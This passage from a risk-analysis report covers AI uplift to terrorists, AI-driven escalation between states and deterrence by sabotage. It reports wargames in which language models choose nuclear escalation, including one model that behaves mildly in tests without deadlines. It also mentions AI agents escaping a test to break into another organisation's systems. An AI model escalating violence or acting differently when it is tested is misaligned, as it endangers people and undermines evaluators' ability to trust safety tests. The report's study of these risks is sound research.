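Murray and colleagues, for example, ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest. The best AI system they knew of had solved numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, but their network needed a single level of ability. They added the five ranks to get 113, then counted up from the easiest task, stopping before the sum of the ranks passed 113. This took them to task 14 (1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105). The network therefore represents the system as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks, even though it had solved three harder ones. Every estimate that relies on BountyBench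 for the AI of 2025 depends on this conversion.

Agreement between the models can come from shared assumptions. Cambridge researchers worked on both Lloyd's scenarios and "Business Blackout", and Halstead and Righetti relied on Lloyd's for their worm estimate. Murray and colleagues used one AI system to supply the opinions of all five simulated experts. They also assumed that attackers have full access to an AI's dangerous abilities and that defenders do not adapt, and both assumptions raise the estimates.

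Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. But a developer that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to release its model, and that decision implies a view of how large the risk is. A very rough estimate may be enough. If the expected damage to regional utilities is between $1 million and $100 million a year, a safeguard that costs $100,000 a year and prevents most of it is clearly worthwhile, while one that costs $1 billion a year is worthwhile only if it also protects against something else. The estimate is too rough to decide by only when the safeguard's cost falls within the range. This will often be the case for civilisation-scale harm, because the range covers so many orders of magnitude.

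Numbers also help people find out why they disagree. Two analysts who differ over whether a risk is "severe" may argue indefinitely. If they learn that they differ only on an intruder's chance of getting from a utility's office network to its controls, they can look for evidence on that, for example by running more tests like Cooling Tower.

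## Trials and case studies of help for terrorists

No terrorist group has killed thousands of people with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Analysts therefore have no historical rate to adjust for the effect of AI, as with hobbyists' attacks on power companies. They have to rely on past plots, trials in which volunteers attempt some of the steps in an attack, and AI developers' assessments of their own models.

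Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, divide the problem into three quantities:

Expected harm = Attempt rate × Success rate × Severity

These correspond to threat, vulnerability and consequence in the usual formula, with threat measured as the number of attempts. AI can move them in different directions. Suppose skilled groups make ten attempts in a decade and one succeeds. If AI encourages ten unskilled people to try as well, and each has a 2% chance, the number of attempts doubles but the overall success rate falls from 10% to 6%. The expected number of successes rises only from 1 to 1.2. If AI instead raised the skilled groups' success rate to 20%, the expected number would double to 2, with no increase in the number of plots police could notice.

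### Why terrorists have rarely used cyberattacks

Officials have long expected terrorists to take up hacking. An FBI director once said that "destructive malware is a bomb, and terrorists want bombs", according to the Counter Extremism Project's *The Cyber Terrorism Risk*. *Cyberterrorism*, a report from the United States Institute of Peace, lists the attractions as anonymity, the potential for massive damage, psychological impact and media coverage. It adds that terrorists had carried out none of the attacks on critical infrastructure recorded by then. The suspects in the 2026 attacks on water systems and food shops are linked to states.

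In one of the best-known cases of sabotage by a lone hacker, Vitek Boden released about 265,000 gallons of untreated sewage in Queensland, Australia, in 2000 because the local authority had turned him down for a job. He had worked for the company that installed the control network, and his laptop contained the software he needed. Few terrorists have had that kind of access and knowledge.

*Cyberterrorism*, in *Perspectives on Terrorism*, gives four reasons why such attacks have not happened. Destructive cyberattacks are harder than bombings, and their effects are less certain. They rarely produce spectacular images. Terrorists tend to come to violence by imitating other violent people, whereas hackers enjoy solving technical puzzles. Plotters who meet online also struggle to trust one another. Covert (2015), in *Cyber Terrorism*, summarises earlier work that also names complexity and image,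 and adds that a group gains little publicity from an attack that looks like an accident. The French refrigeration attack at first looked like a breakdown to the manager in Normandy.

Judging by the tests on simulated networks, AI helps terrorists most by reducing the skill they need. It may also weaken the explanations based on trust and personality, because a plotter who uses an AI model needs fewer accomplices who might be informers, and a violent extremist no longer has to become a hacker first. AI does less to make an attack's effects predictable, since none of those tests required damage that operators could not quickly repair, and it does not make a blackout as spectacular as an explosion.

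How much AI matters therefore depends on which explanation is most important. A lack of skill can't be the only one, because some water plant controllers have been connected to the internet for years with their factory passwords, and terrorists have largely ignored them. This suggests that terrorists prefer physical violence. But they may also have ignored the controllers because easy break-ins usually do little harm, in which case an AI system that could cause lasting damage might change their minds.

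### AI in recent plots

Attackers have already used chatbots to plan conventional violence. Kempkey and colleagues cite a review of 2025 cases that includes the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, the truck attack in New Orleans and the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs. They found little evidence that AI improved the results. David Wells, whom they also cite, found no public case in which AI gave terrorists an ability they would have struggled to get otherwise. Investigators uncovered these plots, so the cases may underrepresent careful users.

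In 2023 researchers tested five AI platforms with prompts that terrorists might use. Prompts about planning attacks got relevant answers 30% of the time. The models are now obsolete, and relevant answers are not necessarily useful.

Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI differs from the bomb-making manuals that have circulated for decades, which can't answer questions or help when something goes wrong. A human mentor can, but might report the plot. A chatbot offers some of the mentor's help with less risk of exposure, particularly if it runs on the plotter's own computer.

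Grégoire Moutaux, a French far-right extremist who planned 15 attacks, went to Ukraine in 2015 and offered a serviceman money for weapons. The serviceman alerted the security services, who let the purchase go ahead under surveillance and arrested Moutaux at the border. A chatbot might have improved his plan, but he would still have needed someone to sell him the weapons.

### Skills from war zones

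Moutaux went to a war zone for weapons, but Kempkey and colleagues worry more about what people learn there. Fighters pick up practical knowledge that is hard to get from a manual or a chatbot, such as how to keep equipment working while an enemy tries to disable it. States also train and equip groups that fight on their behalf.

The main examples of such help involve drones. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones, but the rise in attacks came before those reports, so it can't be evidence that the legion contributed. Ukraine also reportedly sent the Syrian rebel group HTS about 150 drones and 20 operators. According to the same reporting, this help played only a modest part, and HTS had been making its own drones since 2019.

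An older study of Western jihadists who fought abroad found that at most one in nine returned to take part in a domestic plot, but plots that included returnees were more likely to cause deaths.

Kempkey and colleagues rate how likely each of three pathways is to raise the quantities in their model. They use the British government's scale for intelligence assessments, on which "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, "a realistic possibility" 40% to 50%, "likely" 55% to 75% and "highly likely" 80% to 90%. Each cell gives the near-term rating, then the rating for a future with more advanced AI.

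| Pathway | More attempts | Higher success rate | Greater severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills from conflict zones | Unlikely; unlikely | Likely; highly likely | Unlikely; realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI-assisted planning | Realistic possibility; likely | Realistic possibility; likely | Unlikely; realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI-enabled coordination between groups | Unlikely; realistic possibility | Unlikely; realistic possibility | Unlikely; realistic possibility | Low |

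The ratings cover only the direction of a change, so "highly likely" could refer to a success rate that rises from 1% to 1.1%. The ratings are also conditional on armed groups gaining access to capable AI.

Kempkey and colleagues conclude that more wars outside the great powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. The strongest evidence for this is that fighters carry skills from one conflict to another, but these have been conventional skills, and a trained drone pilot is still far from able to kill thousands of people. They acknowledge that they have not seen AI capabilities spread this way. They think this could change if armed groups acquire systems like those Ukraine was using by 2025, in which one person picks a target and several drones coordinate the strike.

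The claim that AI could help terrorist groups coordinate has the weakest support. Iran spent four decades building its network of allied armed groups through training, weapons and money. AI might handle some of the communication and logistics for such a network, but there is no known case of AI making possible an alliance that would otherwise have failed.

### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers have run the kind of controlled experiment in biology that is missing for cyberattacks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Earlier public trials of hands-on laboratory work had ten or fewer participants or were short.

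The researchers assigned 76 people at random to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson on using language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

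The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed them.

The AI group did better on several lesser measures. 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

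Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at least a little at 86%.

The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, which left little room to choose a convenient result afterwards.

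### What the null result can exclude

On the main measure, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. If the true rate with AI were 27%, a trial would produce four or fewer successes among 77 people only about once in a million times, so the result rules that prediction out. But the predicted ratio between the groups, 27 ÷ 12 or 2.25, is inside the interval, so the forecasters may have been right about how much AI helps in relative terms, even though they greatly overestimated how often novices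 would succeed.

The researchers calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success. A non-significant result would therefore occur 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if AI had no effect. Such a result favours "no effect" over a doubling by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, and over a tripling by about 3.5. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group.

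The trial's results make it very unlikely that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. Five people completed the core tasks with only the internet, which provides a baseline. But they all had a fully equipped laboratory and did each task separately. An attacker would have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and carry out the whole process in sequence, and the trial tested none of these steps.

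The result also reflects the AI of mid-2025. In a commentary published by METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers says that four new leading models came out while the trial was running, and he proposes running such trials about every six months. This one cost $1.9 million, which is small for the industry, but a team of four spent more than a year on it. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of the 2026 models.

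### Trials on screens and on paper

AI helps novices much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not making full use of them.

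The largest trial of planning comes from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to plan a chemical, biological or radiological attack, or the smuggling of nuclear material. Some planned with an unreleased AI model and some with only a search engine. Others planned without the model on the first day, then used it to revise their plans on the second. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

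Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, both for people who planned from scratch and for those who revised a plan. Only the improvement in radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and there was no material improvement when the test was repeated.

This rule can miss large relative gains. Specialists also estimated each plan's chance of delivering a weapon. For biological plans made with AI, the lowest average estimate was 7%, which could not have been ten percentage points above the estimate for unassisted plans, even if those had no chance at all. A rise from 2% to 7% would more than triple the estimated chance of success and still not count as material. The scores for accuracy and completeness could have shown a material improvement in biology,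 but they did not. Finding no material uplift still doesn't rule out some uplift, and nobody carried out the plans to see whether the specialists were right.

### Developers' judgements of their own models

Few developers had published any such trial before 2026. Anthropic was the only one of seven large developers to have reported one by July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon, using basic internet resources or a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 said that, based on this and other tests, the company could not rule out a dangerous level of uplift, and Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards.

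In 2026, Anthropic often judged its models by comparing them with one another. In May, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covered tests related to chemical and biological weapons and other dangers, and concluded that the model did not go beyond the company's most capable one. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 judged that model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Readers can learn little from these comparisons unless they know how dangerous the more capable model is.

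The company's release decisions are more informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes two versions, and the one for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain biology tasks. Such safeguards can frustrate legitimate biologists, so a company has a commercial reason to avoid them unless it takes the risk seriously. However, they are a precaution and do not measure uplift.

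*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices made plans with Kimi K3 or with Beam, a model developed by Reflection. Reflection concluded that Beam gave no material uplift, but did not check the plans in a laboratory. Anyone can already download Kimi K3, so the comparison measures only what Beam adds to existing AI. A novice's total gain from AI could be much larger.

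### Do skill and organisation still hold terrorists back?

History supports the view that knowledge alone is not enough. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, its own laboratories and ample money. Its nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed at least 13 people, and its attempts to use biological agents are not known to have killed anyone. Many groups also have reasons not to attempt such attacks. Kempkey and colleagues note that groups with close ties to local people depend on them for recruits and money, and could lose both by killing indiscriminately.

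The laboratory trial also offers some support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a task teaches things that text can't. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

The trial also weakens the usual argument about *tacit skill*, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Growing cells is a standard example, yet more than half of the novices managed it without AI. Participants had much more trouble with a task that involved choosing the right DNA fragments and materials, and the models often gave wrong answers about it. Better models could correct such errors even if users' manual skills did not improve.

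Newer systems may also take over some of the manual laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading AI agents match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology and software. In one test, an AI model wrote a procedure and ran it on a laboratory robot, which joined pieces of DNA. OpenAI has tested whether a model can improve a common laboratory method by proposing changes and learning from the results. These experiments took place in well-equipped laboratories with cooperative staff. A terrorist would have to buy a robot or get past the checks of a company that rents one out, which might make up for a lack of skill but increase the risk of discovery.

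A 2024 RAND trial found that language models did not significantly improve plans for biological attacks, but a December 2025 RAND study concluded that newer models could guide users through the technical work. The models had improved in between, but the studies also tested different things. A model can give correct guidance to a specialist who tests it and still not help a novice who asks the wrong question or can't recognise a bad answer.

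People with basic university training in biology may therefore be a better group to watch than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that they may gain more from AI because they can ask precise questions and judge the replies. There are far fewer of them than novices, and few want to kill, but they start much closer to being able to do so.

AI may more easily replace the organisation needed for a cyberattack than that needed for a biological attack. AI agents can divide up a hacking operation among themselves, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, whereas a biological attack still needs people or machines to obtain and handle materials. Forecasters seem to expect such barriers to matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they associated a fivefold uplift in a future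 laboratory trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Trials with trained biologists would address the most important gap, but METR expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the experiments need closer oversight.

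## Theory and simulations of escalation between states

Nobody can run a trial to test whether AI leads two governments into a war, as researchers can to test whether it helps a novice in a laboratory, so the evidence consists of theory, the history of earlier crises and cyberattacks, and simulations. War between great powers is the most direct route to civilisation-scale harm, because these states can already kill millions of people with nuclear weapons, without help from AI.

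### Five arguments

There are at least five arguments that AI and cyber operations could lead to war, and each works only if all of its premises are true.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in power | AI will soon make a rival much stronger. The rival cannot bind itself not to exploit this. An attack now would stop it at a bearable cost. | A state attacks while it still can |
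| Spying that looks like attack | Spies and saboteurs need the same access to a network. The victim cannot tell which of them it has found. Waiting to find out seems too dangerous. | The victim responds as if an attack had begun |
| Lost decision time | Both sides let automated systems respond to threats. The systems react to each other faster than people can step in. Their responses do real damage. | An error turns into fighting before leaders understand it |
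| Blinded command | A state needs its warning and command systems to retaliate with nuclear weapons. An intruder disables them or seems about to. The state fears that a nuclear strike will follow. | The state launches its weapons before it can lose them |
| Provocation by a third party | An outsider can attack one state and make another look guilty. The victim has to respond before investigators find the culprit. | Two states fight over an attack that neither of them made |

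A shift in power leads to preventive attack. The other four arguments describe inadvertent escalation.

### When a shift in power makes war pay

Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100 points to each of them, and a war would cost each side 15 points. A has a 60% chance of winning today, so a war now is worth 60 − 15 = 45 points to A. Once B has AGI, A's chance will fall to 20%. B could then expect 80 − 15 = 65 points from a war and would not settle for less, which leaves A with 35 at most. A therefore does better by attacking now. B would promise to leave A with 50 points for ever, but nothing could enforce that promise once B was stronger.

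In this example, attacking can be A's better choice because the shift in its chance of winning (40 points) is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting (30 points). But if B's project fails, A keeps its 60% chance of winning and can get up to 75 points in a settlement. Assuming that A always gets the best deal B would accept, attacking is better only if A thinks B's project has more than a 75% chance of success. Doubt about a rival's progress can therefore make a state less likely to attack, although it can also alarm it.

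Nuclear weapons change this calculation by increasing the losses from war. If each side would lose 1,000 points in a war, even a shift from certain victory to certain defeat would not justify starting one. The risk of war therefore depends heavily on whether AGI could free a state from the fear of nuclear retaliation. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of essays from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Its contributors disagree on this question and on much else.

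The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not undo nuclear deterrence. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. To escape such a threat, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroys all of its enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. An attacker that had to find and destroy 100 submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs, with a 99% chance of success against each, would have only about a 37% chance of destroying them all (0.99¹⁰⁰). Even at 99.9% each, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one survived. The attacker also could not rehearse the strike, and Fearon points out that the defender can add decoys, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country to get round its missile defences.

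That calculation treats each weapon separately, but a cyberattack on a shared command system might disable many at once. In testimony to the US Senate titled *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) warned that AGI might enable a "splendid first cyber strike". Fearon replies that states can disconnect nuclear systems from outside networks more thoroughly, and that disabling communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

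This is a good argument that a well-informed leader would not attack. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a state might strike because it wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain a perfect defence. Fearon accepts that small improvements in first-strike ability could bring a costly arms race, and that each side's fear of the other would be most dangerous during a crisis.

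### The race or the wait

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps concludes that fast, visible progress could be safer than slow, secret progress, and that AGI might even prevent crises by forecasting how each side would react to the other's moves.

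Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks the speed of AI development is itself dangerous. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, whereas Kreps expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years. Brundage notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the companies to relax their safeguards if competitors did. He also thinks AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months, while the superpowers had years to develop the ideas and contacts that made the Cold War more stable.

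To compare the two views with invented numbers, suppose a slow approach to AGI takes 20 years, with a 1% chance of war each year, and a fast one takes three years, with a 5% chance each year. The total chance of war is about 18% for the slow approach and 14% for the fast one. But if racing raises the fast approach's annual chance to 7%, its total rises to about 20%, making it the more dangerous of the two. Speed reduces the total risk only if it shortens the dangerous period by a larger factor than it raises the annual risk.

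Kreps's argument depends heavily on the assumption that governments can see roughly how far their rivals have got. A race gives each side reasons to hide its progress, as she partly concedes when she describes openness as a prisoner's dilemma. Without openness, a fast race would combine both dangers. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, explain that openness is hard to enforce because military and civilian AI are often the same thing, so inspectors would have to look into a state's military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware or watermarks.

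Mueller questions whether the runner-up would attack at all. China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy their results and use them more effectively. In that case, destroying American laboratories would be against its interests, because it would want to spy on them.

### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the threat of preventive attack to deter states from racing for dominance through AI. They describe "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), a situation in which any state that tries to dominate the others can expect them to sabotage its project, and so has little reason to try. Rivals could start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training and, as a last resort, bomb data centres.

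The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas this sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds. To keep the threats from leading to war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states agree on which actions would provoke which responses, and build data centres away from cities.

A simple game shows how the threat is meant to work. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

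| | B holds back | B bids for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A bids for dominance** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without sabotage, each state does better by bidding, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both held back. If a state that holds back has a 50% chance of sabotaging a rival's bid, a lone bidder is equally likely to get 5, when its project survives, or −1, when it has spent the money and lost the project. Its average payoff is 2, less than the 3 it would get by holding back. With these payoffs, sabotage deters a lone bid whenever its chance of success is above one in three.

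But A also has to be willing to carry out the threat. If B bids and A does nothing, A gets 0. Sabotage gives A an even chance of restoring the balance, worth 1.5 on average. It might also start a war in which A would lose 100, so sabotage is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below 1.5%. If both sides think the chance is higher, B can ignore the threat.

Suppose instead that A sees B's dominance as a disaster worth −20. Sabotage then improves A's average result from −20 to −8.5, and A should accept up to an 11.5% chance of war. So the belief that makes A's threat credible also makes A willing to run a much greater risk of war.

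Critics can object that nobody knows when a project has become a bid for dominance. AI improves gradually, and a large training run could produce a medical tool or a weapon. Suppose 10 of 100 large projects are real bids, and a state's spies flag 80% of the real bids and 20% of the harmless projects. That makes 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so more than two-thirds of the alarms are false. Supporters can reply that states could agree to limit something easier to observe. Brundage notes that AI depends on identifiable chips and large data centres, but warns that knowing where the chips are does not show how they are being used.

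Sabotage may also fail. A state can harden its data centres, keep copies in several places or hide its best work, and each of these measures weakens the threat that MAIM depends on. Mueller says an AI industry has so many weak points that protecting only some of them may be of little use, but also that crippling the American industry would take more than a few small strikes. Sabotage probably works better against one project than against an entire industry, so it might delay a rival by months rather than create a lasting balance.

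Clear warnings also have a drawback, because a rival that knows exactly which project would provoke an attack can go right up to that limit. Vague warnings avoid this but make mistakes more likely. Mueller adds that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out their threats in the past decade. If Fearon is right that AGI will not let one nuclear power conquer another, states would be risking a war to prevent something much less serious than defeat. Supporters could answer that leaders who fear defeat will consider sabotage anyway, so it is better to have rules for it.

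### How an incident could get out of hand

The argument that spying can cause escalation assumes that the victim feels unable to wait before responding. In peacetime, victims have usually waited. When the United States discovered China's Volt Typhoon hackers in its infrastructure, it did not respond with force, although it had concluded they were doing more than spying. The same discovery during a confrontation over Taiwan would be more dangerous, because a president might have to decide within hours whether the intrusion was the start of an attack.

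Brundage calls the result of lost decision time a "flash war", after the stock market crash of May 2010, in which automated trading sent prices down and back up within about half an hour. A five-second pause in futures trading helped to end that crash. Nobody has the authority to pause two opposing armies, and Brundage thinks hotlines may be too slow. Mueller considers the claim that wars do not start by accident well supported by history. An accident may cause a crisis, but leaders then choose to fight or to stop. That history comes from a time when people controlled the weapons, so it is reassuring only if leaders still have time to choose.

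Attacks on command systems worry planners because nuclear states might respond with nuclear weapons. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States refused in 2022 to rule out using nuclear weapons first, because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage. Fearon argues that a cyberattack on command systems would be temporary. If such an attack is therefore useful mainly as preparation for a strike, a government that discovers one has good reason to expect the strike. An intruder who only wanted to read messages could cause the same fear. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, but this does not settle how far those people will rely on AI for their warnings.

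A provocation works only if the victim acts before it knows who was responsible. France took four weeks to blame Iran publicly for the attack on its refrigerators, and it could wait because the damage was over by morning. An attack that was still killing people would leave much less time to identify the attacker. The provocation could also come from AI agents rather than a terrorist group. If agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese ministry, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Chinese government might find it hard to believe that nobody had ordered the attack.

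### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to war

States have attacked each other's computers for more than three decades, and no known cyberattack has started a war. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, nor did the United States when hackers stole its government's personnel files in an intrusion discovered in 2015.

Governments have sometimes used a cyberattack instead of force. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes, and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. Stuxnet was also reportedly a way to slow Iran's nuclear programme without bombing it. But Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, so Stuxnet only delayed the use of force.

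Cyberattacks can also help an invasion. Bahrami and colleagues describe Russian cyberattacks that accompanied the 2008 ground offensive in Georgia, and a brief power cut in Caracas as American forces entered Venezuela. In both cases the attacker was far stronger and its troops decided the outcome. When Russia invaded Ukraine, a more equal opponent, in 2022, its opening cyberattacks did limited damage and the victims recovered quickly.

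This record has two plausible explanations, with different implications for AI. States may have held back because they feared retaliation or thought the gains too small, in which case better tools need not change their behaviour. Or cyberattacks may have been too weak to be worth going to war over. Bahrami and colleagues favour the second explanation, citing research which found that a gain in an attack's speed, intensity or control usually means a loss in the other two. Threatening a cyberattack is also difficult, because a state that reveals how it could attack shows its rival what to repair.

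Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI is removing these limits and propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If attackers disable ten sites a day and crews restore eight, 60 sites will be out of action after a month, even though each outage is short. Nobody has yet kept up attacks like these against a capable defender, and attackers would need a new way in after every repair. The lead authors work for the security companies Dreadnode and Cisco.

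The record of past cyberattacks cannot rule out a small chance that any one attack will start a war. If that chance were 0.1% for each serious cyberattack by a state, 100 attacks a year would make the annual chance of war about 10%, and if AI doubled the number of attacks, it would be about 18%. More frequent attacks could therefore make war more likely even if each one were as mild as those of the past.

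### Language models as heads of state

There are no historical cases of AI systems advising leaders in a nuclear crisis, so researchers have run simulations in which language models play the leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an early and influential study of this kind, though the models it used are now obsolete. In each run, one model played all eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination.

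The researchers scored each action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation, through 4 for posturing, to 60 for a nuclear attack. No model's score fell significantly over the game. The scale affects how this result looks, because a country that postures once and de-escalates once still gets a positive score. GPT-3.5 had the largest increase, from 10.15 to 26.02 in the scenario with no initial conflict. The researchers report this as a 256% increase, but it is 156%.

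Nuclear attacks made up only 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions in that scenario, but the eight countries took hundreds of actions per game, so there were 1.2 nuclear attacks in an average game. GPT-4 and Claude 2 made none. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. About 7% of its actions were nuclear attacks, and it once explained one: "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues call their results a proof of concept and warn that the wording of the prompts probably affected them.

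*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Accidents sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one, and only the affected player knew it was an accident. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

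| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached "limited nuclear use" or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Twice, both through accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once, by choice |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

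The 95% figure is probably too high. It appears to include every action at or above "limited nuclear use", but two of the higher options are threats to destroy cities, which a player could make without firing anything. In one game, Claude chose such a threat and explained that it was "staying below actual nuclear use". Accidents could also push a player past the "limited nuclear use" threshold.

The rules and prompts favoured escalation as well. In each turn, territory went to whichever side had escalated further, and a side that gained enough territory won. In one scenario, both players read that the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation", and in another that "all options must be considered". A model that escalates under these conditions may simply be following its instructions. Repeating the games with a rule that any nuclear use counts as a defeat for both sides would help show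 how much of the escalation comes from the models.

GPT-5.2's change under a deadline is the most interesting result for anyone who tests models for safety, because the model would have looked harmless in a test without deadlines. It lost six games, including all four without a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, this would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. However, the games with deadlines also used different and more threatening stories, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

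These experiments show how particular models respond to particular prompts, but they don't show how governments would act, because a head of state has advisers, voters and a family, and can question the rules of the situation. The results matter more directly if officials take advice from such models. The US military was already testing five language models for planning in 2023, and Rivera and colleagues warn that officials might come to follow a model's advice with little thought.

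Comparisons with people suggest that the models are more aggressive. Rivera and colleagues say that people in similar games tend to act more cautiously, and suggest that the models may have learned from a literature that covers how wars escalate much more than how they are avoided. They also cite research from before language models which found that heavily computerised wargames were more likely to end in nuclear use. Payne's experiment had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have fired fewer weapons under the same rules. He cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models directly with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario. In his summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

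## Crisis exercises with officials and experts

Language models are poor stand-ins for heads of state, so researchers also run exercises with people who have worked in government. In a *tabletop exercise*, a facilitator describes an imaginary crisis to a group, and the participants say what they would do without moving troops or touching real networks.

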